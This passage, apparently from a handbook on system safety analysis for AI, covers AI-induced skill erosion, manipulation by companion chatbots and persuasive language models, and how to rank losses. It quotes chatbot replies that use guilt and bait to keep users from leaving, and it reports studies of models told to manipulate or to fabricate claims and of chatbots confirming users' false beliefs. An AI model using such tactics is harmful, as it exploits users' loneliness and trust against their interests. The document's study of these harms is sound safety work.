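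The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. An average of seventeen months passed between their first and last phases, and doctors who have done only a few hundred colonoscopies may still be improving. If they would have improved without AI, their unchanged detection rate means they missed that improvement. Pedersen and colleagues had no group of trainees who went without AI throughout, so they could not check this. The same problem affects a three-year study they cite, by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not fall after AI was introduced.

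### Learners who never acquire the skill

The evidence for missed learning is better, because researchers can give AI to some learners and withhold it from others. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports such a trial with nearly a thousand high school pupils. It covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, with a version instructed to safeguard their learning, or without AI. The ordinary chatbot raised practice grades by 48% and the guarded one by 127%. When the researchers took AI away, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot got grades 17% lower than pupils who had never had one. The guarded version largely avoided this harm.

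Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar trial with working adults. The participants were 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower and had not been significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was largest on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks, a median of three against one, and had resolved them on their own.

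How the programmers used the assistant seems to have made a large difference to their quiz scores. Four who had it write the code finished fastest and averaged 39%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%, and two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have picked the better habits. The session took about an hour and nobody needed Trio afterwards, whereas Shen and Tamkin note that real skills form over months or years.

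The longest record comes from ALEKS, an online mathematics program owned by the publisher McGraw Hill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of its data to compare word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but a graph problem is much harder to hand over because it requires reading a plot and moving things on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. In college placement tests, unsupervised students also sped up on word problems but supervised students did not, so it is unlikely that students had simply become quicker at mathematics.

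Students also appear to have learned less. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students had previously answered correctly, about 53% would now. In unsupervised tests, the same odds rose by 85%. The supervised result is based on 6,698 answers, and its margin of error runs from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. Rismanchian and colleagues never observed anyone using AI, and the data on study time and test results come from different students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill.

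AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Those with AI did better on an unaided test straight afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor but faded among those who had it write for them. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a similar split among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising programming. Users who showed signs of replacing practice with AI tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to the rosters of two elite programming contests.

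An entry worded "learners use AI" would therefore count some gains as losses. An entry could avoid this by specifying the loss as "learners who complete a course are worse at doing its core tasks unaided than learners were before the tool arrived".

### Organisations that cannot manage without the tool

Evidence of dependence is thinner and comes mostly from older software. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues studied an IT service firm that had automated the accounting for its fixed assets, such as equipment. The software seemed to work well. When a manager decided to discontinue it, the firm discovered that its employees had lost skills without anyone realising, and their daily work suffered. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), by the same researchers, describes how this happens. As people rely more on automation, they pay less attention to what it is doing, stop maintaining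 their own skills and stop assessing its output. Both workers and managers may fail to notice that skills are eroding.

A case study like this can show how dependence arises, but not how common it is. Nobody has measured how well an entire profession can work without AI, and the trials of pupils and programmers don't measure it either. A generation of programmers could be weak at debugging while the profession kept enough experts to work without AI.

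### When handing over the task is the purpose

Eroded skills are hard to fit into STPA because the state that worries people, someone handing a task to AI, is usually what the buyer paid for. "Endoscopists let the AI look for polyps" therefore cannot be a hazard, just as "aircraft in flight" cannot be one in Leveson and Thomas's example.

The analyst can fix this by adding what makes the reliance dangerous: "The hospital relies on the tool for a task without retaining the ability to detect its failures and recover from them." The hospital doesn't need to be in this state, and it can prevent it because it controls its own rotas and training. In the worst case, the tool starts to miss one type of growth, nobody notices, and patients develop cancers that a doctor could have prevented. Penttinen makes nearly the same distinction in *Technology-induced erosion of skills*. Organisations have to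 give up obsolete skills to benefit from automation, but they have a problem if workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand and cannot respond when the automation fails.

The hazard can be restated as a safety constraint. For every task it hands over, the hospital must keep enough people who can detect a failure and do the task themselves. The analyst still has to specify how many people are enough and how quickly they must step in. An accounts department might have a month to recover, but an endoscopist in the middle of a procedure has minutes. The constraint applies to the hospital as a whole, so most of its doctors could lose the skill if a few kept it up. A doctor who takes pride in the skill may object, and the handbook's rule allows that doctor to list its decline as a loss in its own right.

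Detecting failures and recovering from them are also different abilities. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz and tested debugging, code reading and concepts, partly because people need these skills to supervise AI. The gap was largest in debugging, so a firm that relies on its junior programmers to catch the AI's mistakes may be relying on the ability that AI-assisted training damages most.

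The repaired hazard does not cover learners, who have not yet acquired the skill. The original problem hardly arises for them, because a course is meant to teach them. "The tool does the exercises through which learners would acquire the skill" can therefore be listed as a hazard without changes. The guarded chatbot in the Turkish trial is evidence that developers can prevent it without withdrawing the tool.

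### How much skill goes before anyone can stop the decline

Suppose that a profession's unaided skill falls by 3% a year after a tool arrives. It takes two years for anyone to detect the decline, and three more to correct it by changing training rules, budgets and rotas. By the time the decline stops, the profession has lost

3% × (2 + 3) = 15%

of its skill, or about 14% if each year's fall is 3% of what was left. Only 6% had gone when the alarm was raised. The other 9% goes while people who know about the problem are trying to fix it.

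The figures are invented, but they show how an analyst should set an alarm. If the stakeholders refuse to accept a loss of skill greater than 10%, and 9% will be lost during the correction, someone has to raise the alarm when skill has fallen by 1%, about four months after the decline begins. No hospital could measure such a small change in time to raise the alarm. Even with 1,443 procedures, the Polish study could only place the fall in detection between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points.

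A hospital can avoid this problem in two ways. It can prepare the correction in advance, for example by keeping experienced trainers on staff. If correction then takes one year instead of three, the hospital can wait for a 7% loss before raising the alarm. Alternatively, it can require regular practice without AI from the day it introduces the tool, before any sign of decline.

Skills are unlikely to decline at a steady rate. If AI did cause the drop in Poland, the endoscopists lost about a fifth of their detection rate within three months, and a yearly check would have come too late to catch any of it. In a profession that loses skill mainly when people retire, the decline might be slow for a decade and then fast.

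### Early indicators, baselines and comparison groups

An early indicator measures something that changes before the skill does, usually practice. For the endoscopists, it could be how many colonoscopies each one performs without AI every month. For accountants, it could be whether they can explain an entry that the software made last week. According to the handbook, analysts can develop such indicators from the scenarios they write in STPA's fourth step.

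Study time on ALEKS is a good example because the program records it automatically. But less time on a task does not always mean less learning. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, and they learned more. An indicator based on writing time would have wrongly suggested that they learned less. Analysts need to check any such indicator against unaided tests, as Rismanchian and colleagues did with supervised tests.

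Results achieved with the tool are a poor guide to learning, since the Turkish pupils' practice grades went up while their learning went down. People's own reports of their AI use can also be unreliable. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an earlier study of 70 undergraduates in which more than half of those whose records clearly showed AI use denied it.

Most organisations already collect data on output, but these data reveal little about whether skills are eroding. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) calls this problem the "stock–formation gap": existing records show how people use the skills they have far more readily than how newcomers form them. For example, a software company can count the code its junior programmers deliver, but the count does not show whether they could fix that code themselves.

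To detect a decline, an analyst also needs a baseline from before the tool arrived. Pedersen and colleagues had 1,753 colonoscopies from before their doctors used AI. A hospital that starts measuring only after installing the system can't recover its baseline, so it needs to define the loss before buying the system. Learners have no earlier skill level to compare with, so the analyst needs a comparison group that trains without the tool.

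Such comparison groups are becoming hard to maintain. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that more and more developers were declining to join its productivity experiment because they did not want to work without AI. In the first trial run for Shen and Tamkin's study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning in the next run, about 25% still did. Comparison groups can also be unfair to others. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with AI, so a group kept without it would miss more of its patients' polyps.

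A staggered introduction avoids some of this. If a chain of hospitals installs the system at half its sites a year before the rest, the late sites serve as a comparison group for that year, and every site eventually gets the system. Where everyone has the tool already, analysts can compare tasks that AI does with tasks it cannot yet do, as the ALEKS study did. That comparison will not last either. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that AI agents that can operate a browser will be able to do the graph problems too.

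### Discounting and the Collingridge dilemma

Even a well-measured loss can seem unimportant if it is far enough away. Economists usually discount future costs, which means counting them as smaller the later they fall. Suppose an AI tool saves a hospital £400,000 today, but in 20 years the hospital will have to spend £1 million on retraining its staff. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that future cost is worth

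£1,000,000 ÷ 1.03²⁰ ≈ £554,000

today, and the tool is a bad bargain. At 5%, the cost shrinks to about £377,000 and the tool looks worth buying. The hospital's decision therefore turns on two percentage points that have nothing to do with medicine.

Discounting makes sense for money, because the hospital could invest its savings and have more to spend later. It is much harder to justify for health, because a cancer that a doctor misses in 2046 will be as bad for the patient as one missed today. Many organisations also discount the future steeply without calculating anything. Rinta-Kahila (2024) observes that firms with annual or quarterly targets favour short-term improvements, and that in the accounting case efficiency gains overshadowed abstract concerns about expertise until something went wrong.

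Analysts can list a loss in STPA without choosing a discount rate, because a loss only has to be unacceptable to stakeholders. They should therefore enter the loss at its full size, with the date they expect it. Anyone who later discounts it to compare it with other losses should record the rate.

David Collingridge described a further difficulty with delay in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society could easily change it but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. A hospital can easily refuse an AI system it has not yet bought, but it has almost no evidence on which to decide. Fifteen years after buying the system, it may have the evidence it needs, but it will have built its staffing, training and budget around the system. The refusal of some developers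 to take part in METR's experiment suggests that AI can become this embedded in programming within a few years.

Given the dilemma, the lag calculation is too optimistic because it treats correction time as fixed. Three years might be enough while experienced staff can still teach. Once they have retired, the hospital would first have to find or train the trainers. Collingridge advised preferring technologies that people can correct cheaply if they turn out to be a mistake. For the hospital, this could mean a short contract, a few clinics that keep working without AI, and a budget for trainers that nobody may cut on the grounds that the system is working well.

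### Skills that nobody misses

Many skills have disappeared without anyone wanting them back. Few engineers can use a slide rule, for example, and their bridges are no worse. Even in the accounting case, Rinta-Kahila reports that the manager still considered the software highly beneficial and blamed the trouble on complacency. A list that treated the loss of any skill as unacceptable would have required clerks to keep adding up columns by hand.

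A good tool can more than make up for the skill it erodes. The less experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 31.9% of colonoscopies before AI and 39.5% with it. Suppose that using AI then cut their unaided rate by six percentage points, the size of the fall in Poland, to 25.9%. If the system is unavailable for a fraction *f* of procedures, their overall rate is 39.5 − 13.6*f* per cent. This stays above the original 31.9% until *f* reaches about 0.56, so patients would on average be better off even if the tool failed half the time. This is only a rough guide because it combines two studies that counted different growths. The experienced doctors did not improve significantly with AI, so they would have no significant gain to offset any loss of skill.

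Even when average results are good, the loss of skill is acceptable only if the work can wait while the tool is down or a backup exists. A hospital can postpone a routine colonoscopy for a few days, but not treatment for a patient who is bleeding.

Someone must be able to notice the tool's mistakes without using the lost skill. This is often possible when the result can be tested, as when a program crashes or a bridge design fails a separate calculation. It is much harder with colonoscopy, because a laboratory can examine a growth that the doctor removed but not one that both the doctor and the AI missed.

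Losing a skill is acceptable only if nothing else important depends on it. Engineers gave up slide rules without losing their understanding of bridges, but a pupil who never learns fractions will struggle with algebra. Penttinen's test also requires that nobody remain accountable for work they can no longer judge. If endoscopists cannot tell when the AI is wrong, responsibility for missed growths must pass to someone who can, such as the manufacturer.

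If all these conditions hold, stakeholders can reasonably leave the loss off the list, unless one of them values the skill for its own sake. The analyst should record the conditions as assumptions, name someone to check them every year, and reconsider the loss if any condition stops holding, for instance because the manufacturer has gone out of business.

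## Stating a loss when the concept is disputed: manipulation

Manipulation is harder to state as a loss than the loss of a skill is. Stakeholders may all want "manipulation of users" on the list but disagree about whether a given conversation was an example. With a lost skill, people can usually agree on what the skill was, even if they disagree about whether it matters.

Companion chatbots illustrate the problem. Apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer friendship or romance with an AI character, and most of them earn more when people stay longer. Suppose a lonely user types that it is time for bed. The chatbot might plead, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" Or it might try to prolong the conversation by saying, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp,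 2025) takes both messages from the replies of real apps.

### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers have proposed many definitions of manipulation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) finds difficulties with all the main ones. Four of them differ on whether the plea and the hook count as manipulation.

On one account, manipulation bypasses reason. If bypassing reason means working without any conscious thought, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, neither message is manipulative, because the user reads it and decides what to do. If it means any influence other than giving reasons, both messages are manipulative, but the definition is too broad, because it also covers dressing up for a job interview.

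Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people do not notice and could not easily notice. The plea's purpose is open. The hook's purpose is less open, since the user may simply think that the chatbot has something to say. Some philosophers require only a hidden intention, and on that view the company's interest in longer sessions could make the plea manipulative too. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips are rarely hidden, yet most people call them manipulation.

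Other accounts refer to the person's interests. Anne Barnhill's definition covers influence that makes someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal, in ways that are typically or probably not in that person's self-interest. Whether our user was manipulated may then depend on how staying affects them. Ten more minutes of company might relieve their loneliness, or might leave them short of sleep before an early shift. But a person can also be manipulated for their own good. In the encyclopedia's example, a man manipulates a woman into not going back to an abusive partner. Many people would approve but still think an honest method would have been better.

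Joel Rudinow's 1978 account of manipulation covers deception and playing on a supposed weakness. The plea fits because it plays on loneliness. The hook plays on curiosity, which is hardly a weakness, but it would fit as deception if the chatbot had nothing more to say.

| Account | The plea | The hook |
|---|---|---|
| Bypasses conscious thought | No | No |
| Hidden influence | No, unless a hidden commercial motive is enough | Probably |
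| Against the person's interests | Depends on what staying costs | Depends on what staying costs |
| Deceives or exploits a weakness | Yes | Only if the chatbot has nothing to say |

Software adds a further difficulty because many accounts of manipulation require intent. An algorithm that tries out thousands of replies and keeps those that hold people's attention could settle on the plea without anyone having meant it to. Michael Klenk argues that influencing people without caring whether the method shows them good reasons is enough to count as manipulation. An analyst using STPA can leave open whether manipulation requires intent, because a hazard can exist without anyone intending it.

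### Defining the loss by results or by means

An analyst can write the loss in two ways. An outcome definition describes a change in what people believe, choose or suffer, such as "a user loses sleep, money or time with other people because the chatbot kept them talking". A process definition describes the use of forbidden means, whatever the result, such as "a user who wants to leave has to resist guilt, threats or bait".

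| | Outcome definition | Process definition |
|---|---|---|
| Catches | Harm from any tactic, including new ones | Attempts that fail, and attempts the user does not mind |
| Misses | Manipulation that does no measurable damage | Harm from tactics that nobody thought to forbid |
| Wrongly includes | Honest persuasion, if any change of mind counts | Harmless uses of a listed tactic, as in a game |
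| How to measure it | Compare people who met the system with similar people who did not | Read or classify the system's messages |

The process version looks like a hazard, because designers can control what a chatbot writes. Whether it is also a loss depends on what the stakeholder objects to. A stakeholder who cares only about results would list the lost sleep as the loss and the plea as a hazard leading to it, while one who thinks nobody should face such pressure would list the pressure itself as a loss.

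*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, accommodates both views. It holds that manipulation always does "process harm", because it undermines people's ability to decide for themselves, but does "outcome harm" only if it works and leaves the person worse off.

The two stakeholders can therefore disagree about the loss and still want the same safety constraint, that the chatbot must not plead with a user who says goodbye. They reach different conclusions when a forbidden tactic does no damage, or when damage occurs without one. Recent experiments have produced examples of both.

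### Goodbyes on companion apps

To find out how common such replies are, De Freitas and colleagues sent 1,200 goodbyes to six popular companion apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. Across five of the apps, 37% of replies used guilt, bait or some other emotional tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used none of these tactics.

The researchers then had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People stayed for another 16 seconds on average after a neutral farewell, compared with 42 seconds after the plea and 98 after the hook. Curiosity explained much of the hook's effect, while enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Among a sample of people who kept writing after one of the tactics, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

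Every plea and every hook is a loss under the process definition, but there may be no loss under the outcome definition, since few people would call 82 seconds unacceptable. The participants had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes and were paid to take part, so the experiment cannot show how a year of nightly pleas would affect a lonely person.

In another experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to give up the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply and 70 after the plea. After the hook it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply, even though people rated the hook as more manipulative. A company that relied on complaints and cancellations would therefore drop the plea and keep the hook, which held people longest.

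### Persuasion with facts

Political persuasion poses the opposite problem, because people's views can change a good deal without any obvious trick. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The average conversation moved opinion by about 9 points compared with a control group. In a follow-up on GPT-4o, around two fifths of the effect remained after a month.

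The researchers also compared eight strategies. Models told to offer facts and evidence moved people most, by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point on average.

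If the loss were "a person's political opinion changes after talking to a chatbot", the chatbot that supplied the most evidence would count as the most harmful, and few stakeholders would accept that. They might prefer to list false claims instead, and the experiments support listing these as a separate loss. Raters judged 81% of the models' claims accurate overall, but instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its figure from 78% to 62%.

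However, the false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers instructed a model to fabricate information, it made more false claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. An entry about false claims would therefore protect people from being misinformed, but a developer could satisfy it and still shift opinion just as much.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates during the 2024 American presidential campaign or the 2025 election campaigns in Canada and Poland. In the United States, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved Trump supporters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The American effect was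 several times larger than researchers usually find for television adverts.

According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so on the hidden-influence account this was hardly manipulation, however far their preferences moved. But being open about the aim doesn't make the argument fair. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told AIhub that arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". A chatbot could make ten true statements in a candidate's favour and leave out one fact that would have changed the voter's mind. A list of forbidden tactics would probably miss this omission, while a definition based on outcomes would cover it only if it also covered honest persuasion.

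A human standard, under which an AI's influence becomes unacceptable once it exceeds that of a skilled person, is unattractive because a developer using it would already have to report a loss without knowing whether the AI had manipulated anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found that the AI was more persuasive than the experts.

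### Whether forbidden tactics predict results

Developers would like to measure the process and infer the outcome, because they can check a model's messages before release. Akbulut and colleagues tested whether this works, using Gemini 3 Pro and 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some read cards that favoured one side, while others talked to a model with a secret goal, such as winning support for the policy. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics in one version, and in the other gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

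An AI judge looked for eight tactics in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other. But the two models did not differ significantly in how often people changed their views on the policy or agreed to sign a petition. Both did better than the cards.

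People exposed to appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to move in the model's direction, while those exposed to attacks on an outside group were more likely to. This does not prove that guilt backfires, because a model may use guilt more when someone is already resisting. Researchers would have to assign the tactics at random to find out, as De Freitas and colleagues did in their study of goodbyes.

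The results also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on supplements, where the version not told to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. Indian participants differed from British and American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. A developer therefore can't assume that a chatbot's test results with British voters hold for Indian patients.

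Process tests are also weak because they depend on someone's list of tactics. The plea is an obvious appeal to guilt, but "I want to say one more thing" does not clearly fit any of the eight listed, so a companion app could pass DeepMind's test while using the hook that kept people longest.

Simulated users can also distort a process test. *CogManip* (2026) compares manipulative behaviour in 13 models, using GPT-4o as both the simulated user and the judge. This method is inexpensive and repeatable, and lets a developer compare one version of a model with the next. But when Akbulut and colleagues replaced people with simulated users, the model they tested used manipulative tactics more often, so the manipulation rate in such a test may differ from the rate real users encounter.

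### When the user approves

Akbulut and colleagues studied a model with a hidden goal, but in ordinary use people often ask a chatbot to make judgements for them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 in *Who's in Charge?*. They looked for "disempowerment", meaning that a person comes to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. Disempowerment is broader than manipulation because it can happen without anyone manipulating the person.

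A single conversation seldom shows someone's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude Opus 4.5 rated this potential in each relevant conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Typically, a chatbot confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy or a divine mission. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those on software.

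These figures are rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a scale with only four levels. The researchers also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could rarely tell what the user did next.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The users an analyst would describe as harmed were, if anything, more satisfied than others. Users who rate conversations may not be typical, and each rating covered the whole conversation, so they may have been approving of something else. But the result fits the research on sycophancy, in which people trusted the chatbots that flattered them.

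Some users who sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written later came back with regrets, saying things like "it wasn't me". Conversations in which users seemed to have acted against their own values received fewer thumbs-up ratings than average. But where users had adopted a false belief and acted on it, ratings were above average, and most of these users still held the belief. Regret is therefore good evidence of a loss, but a lack of regret does little to rule one out.

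An analyst should not simply overrule a satisfied user. If analysts can dismiss a user's approval as a symptom of manipulation, they can call any change of mind a harm. They can avoid this by using the person's own judgement from another time. A companion app could ask new users when they want to stop at night, and count a loss when the chatbot keeps them past that hour. It could also ask them a week later whether they are glad they stayed.

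Another way is to list a loss suffered by someone who does object. If a chatbot confirms a man's belief that his sister is spying on him, he may deny having lost anything, but his sister can list the loss of his trust without claiming to know his mind better than he does. The satisfied user can also add an entry, such as "the app ends a conversation that I wanted to continue", and designers must then take both into account.

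### Where laws and company rules draw the line

Legislators and developers have combined means and results in different ways. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system also materially distorts someone's behaviour, intentionally or not, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". It therefore requires both a forbidden means and a bad result, although Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act as defining manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

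Under the European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the harm may be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on factors such as how severe and reversible it is, how vulnerable the person is, and whether its effects build up over time. This buildup matters for companion apps, because one plea that makes a user lose a minute of sleep would not meet the condition, but a year of pleas that drew a depressed teenager away from friends might.

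Developers can voluntarily use the general-purpose AI code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. Those who sign its safety chapter must assess "harmful manipulation" as one of four named risks from the most capable models. This risk covers distortion of beliefs or behaviour on a large scale or among people who make high-stakes decisions.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the dangerous abilities it tests for. The new threshold covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and so cause severe harm. OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, after including it in 2023. It chose to address the risk through the Model Spec, investigations of misuse, and usage policies that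 restricted political campaigning.

| Rule | What it covers | Would one plea to a lonely user count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Forbidden techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | No, unless it added to serious harm |
| Code of practice (2025) | Models that could distort beliefs or behaviour on a large scale | No |
| DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Models able to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm | No |
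| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Persuasion no longer tracked | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Steering users by psychological manipulation or by concealing facts | Probably, whatever the result |

The two company frameworks differ less than they seem to, because both concern abilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI decided persuasion did not belong in that category, and kept a process rule for its models' everyday behaviour. The findings on persuasion with facts suggest why a threshold for ability is hard to set, since the same ability lets a model mislead a voter or explain a vaccine to a nervous parent.

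The legal ban is the minimum for a loss list, so a stakeholder who objects to the plea can list it even if no regulator would act against it.

### A working definition for one product

Some philosophers doubt that anyone will ever define manipulation. It may be what they call an essentially contested concept, one whose proper use people will always dispute. Several of these philosophers think practical work can continue anyway. Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that people object to, then asking whether that feature is a problem. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who proposes a right not to be manipulated, thinks an approximate definition is enough to pick out what governments should regulate.

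A team analysing a companion app could follow this advice by leaving the word "manipulation" out of its entries:

- Loss: a user who has said goodbye has to resist guilt, threats or bait in order to leave.
- Loss: a user gives up sleep, money or time with other people that they had wanted to keep.
- Hazard: the chatbot answers a goodbye with a message that pressures or tempts the user to stay.
- Safety constraint: the chatbot must answer a goodbye by ending the conversation, unless the user appears to be in danger.

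People who define manipulation differently can support this constraint for different reasons. One objects to exploiting loneliness, another to hidden commercial motives, and a third to lost sleep. The constraint does not apply when someone's goodbye sounds like a plan for suicide, because almost everybody would want the chatbot to keep talking to that person and put them in touch with help.

The team can test the constraint by repeating the audit of goodbyes before each release. Flourish had no violations in 200 attempts, which shows that a companion app can work without these tactics. But the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. At that rate, an app that received a million goodbyes a day would violate the constraint about 15,000 times a day. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, the team would need about 3,000 goodbyes without a violation.

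For the second loss, the team could give a random half of its users a version that always ends the conversation politely, then compare how long people stay after saying goodbye and how they feel about it a week later. This experiment only removes manipulation, so it avoids the objection that ethics committees would rightly raise to adding manipulation to a product for a study.

Who writes the entries still matters. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful it would be for an AI to receive each of 150 requests. Requests linked to crime or harm to children scored higher, and those linked to psychological harm scored lower. People who had encountered more abuse online gave higher ratings. The requests were not about manipulation in particular, but a team that kept only the losses with the highest average ratings would probably drop the plea, especially if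 nobody on the team had ever received one.

The agreement is also narrow. It depends on a goodbye being a clear sign of what the user wants, and on almost nobody except the company benefiting from the plea. A chatbot that answers questions about an election has no such sign. Its stakeholders could probably agree that it is a loss if a voter relies on a false claim, or if a voter takes advice from a chatbot without knowing that someone has instructed it to favour a candidate. Both losses are testable. The second would have been absent from the experiments by Lin and colleagues, because participants knew what the AI was trying to do.

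Supporters of different candidates would find it much harder to agree on omissions. Every answer leaves something out, and they will disagree about which missing facts mattered. The team could ask people from each party to mark the facts they think an answer should have included, then require the facts that all of them marked. Facts that only one side wants would stay in dispute, and the team would have to record their omission as a loss it does not yet know how to state.

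## Ranking losses when stakeholders disagree

Safety engineers usually rank losses by sorting them into severity levels. Leveson's book illustrates this with a robot that inspects the Space Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles between flights and applies a waterproofing chemical to them.

| Level | Losses |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of the shuttle and its crew; death or serious injury in the processing building |
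| 2 | Damage that delays a launch or costs more than *x* dollars; injury with long-term or permanent effects |
| 3 | Minor injury; cheaper damage that delays nothing; damage to the robot |

Analysts then trace each hazard to the losses it could cause. In *Improving the Standard Risk Matrix using STPA* (2019), Leveson has stakeholders judge the severity of each loss, and each hazard takes its severity from the losses linked to it. If the robot's arm could kill a technician, uncontrolled movement of the arm is a level 1 hazard. A hazard that could damage only the robot is level 3, and engineers deal with it later.

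This works well for losses of one kind, since nearly everyone agrees that a death is worse than a bruise. But level 2 includes both a permanent injury and a delayed launch, and no engineering fact makes those two equal. Ranking them together is a value judgement, and the level number doesn't record the reasons for it. Whoever fills in *x* makes another value judgement by deciding how much money is equivalent to a lasting injury.

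The safety policy that accompanies the example requires engineers to eliminate or mitigate every hazard that could injure a person or damage the shuttle, but only to make a "reasonable effort" where the robot or other equipment is at risk. It therefore treats a minor injury and a broken robot differently, even though they are at the same level.

The losses from AI differ even more in kind. To sort them into levels, stakeholders would have to decide whether a leaked diary is as bad as a term of lost learning, and some philosophers doubt that such things can be compared on a single scale. Levels can also fail to distinguish between losses. Leveson warns that when consequences are uncertain, judging by the worst case gives every event a high severity. Almost any wrong answer from a chatbot could somehow contribute to a death, so nearly everything would be placed at level 1.

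### When doing nothing also causes a loss

Most engineers can fall back on a safe option. A missile that nobody launches by accident hurts nobody. In Leveson's analysis of drug safety there is no such option, because the list contains two opposed losses:

- Patients get a treatment that harms their health.
- Patients do not get the treatment they need.

The hazards follow the same division. The public may be exposed to an unsafe drug, or people may take a good drug unsafely. Patients may also go without an effective drug because nobody developed it, approval took too long, or they cannot afford it. The resulting requirements conflict, since longer trials catch more side effects but keep sick people waiting. In the United States, one office of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must both judge whether new drugs are safe and avoid delaying useful ones unnecessarily.

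Severity levels don't resolve this conflict, because a death from a side effect and a death while waiting for approval both belong at the highest level. Regulators need to know how many patients would die each way and whether they can tell the two groups apart. If they can, a label that restricts the drug to the patients it would save reduces both losses.

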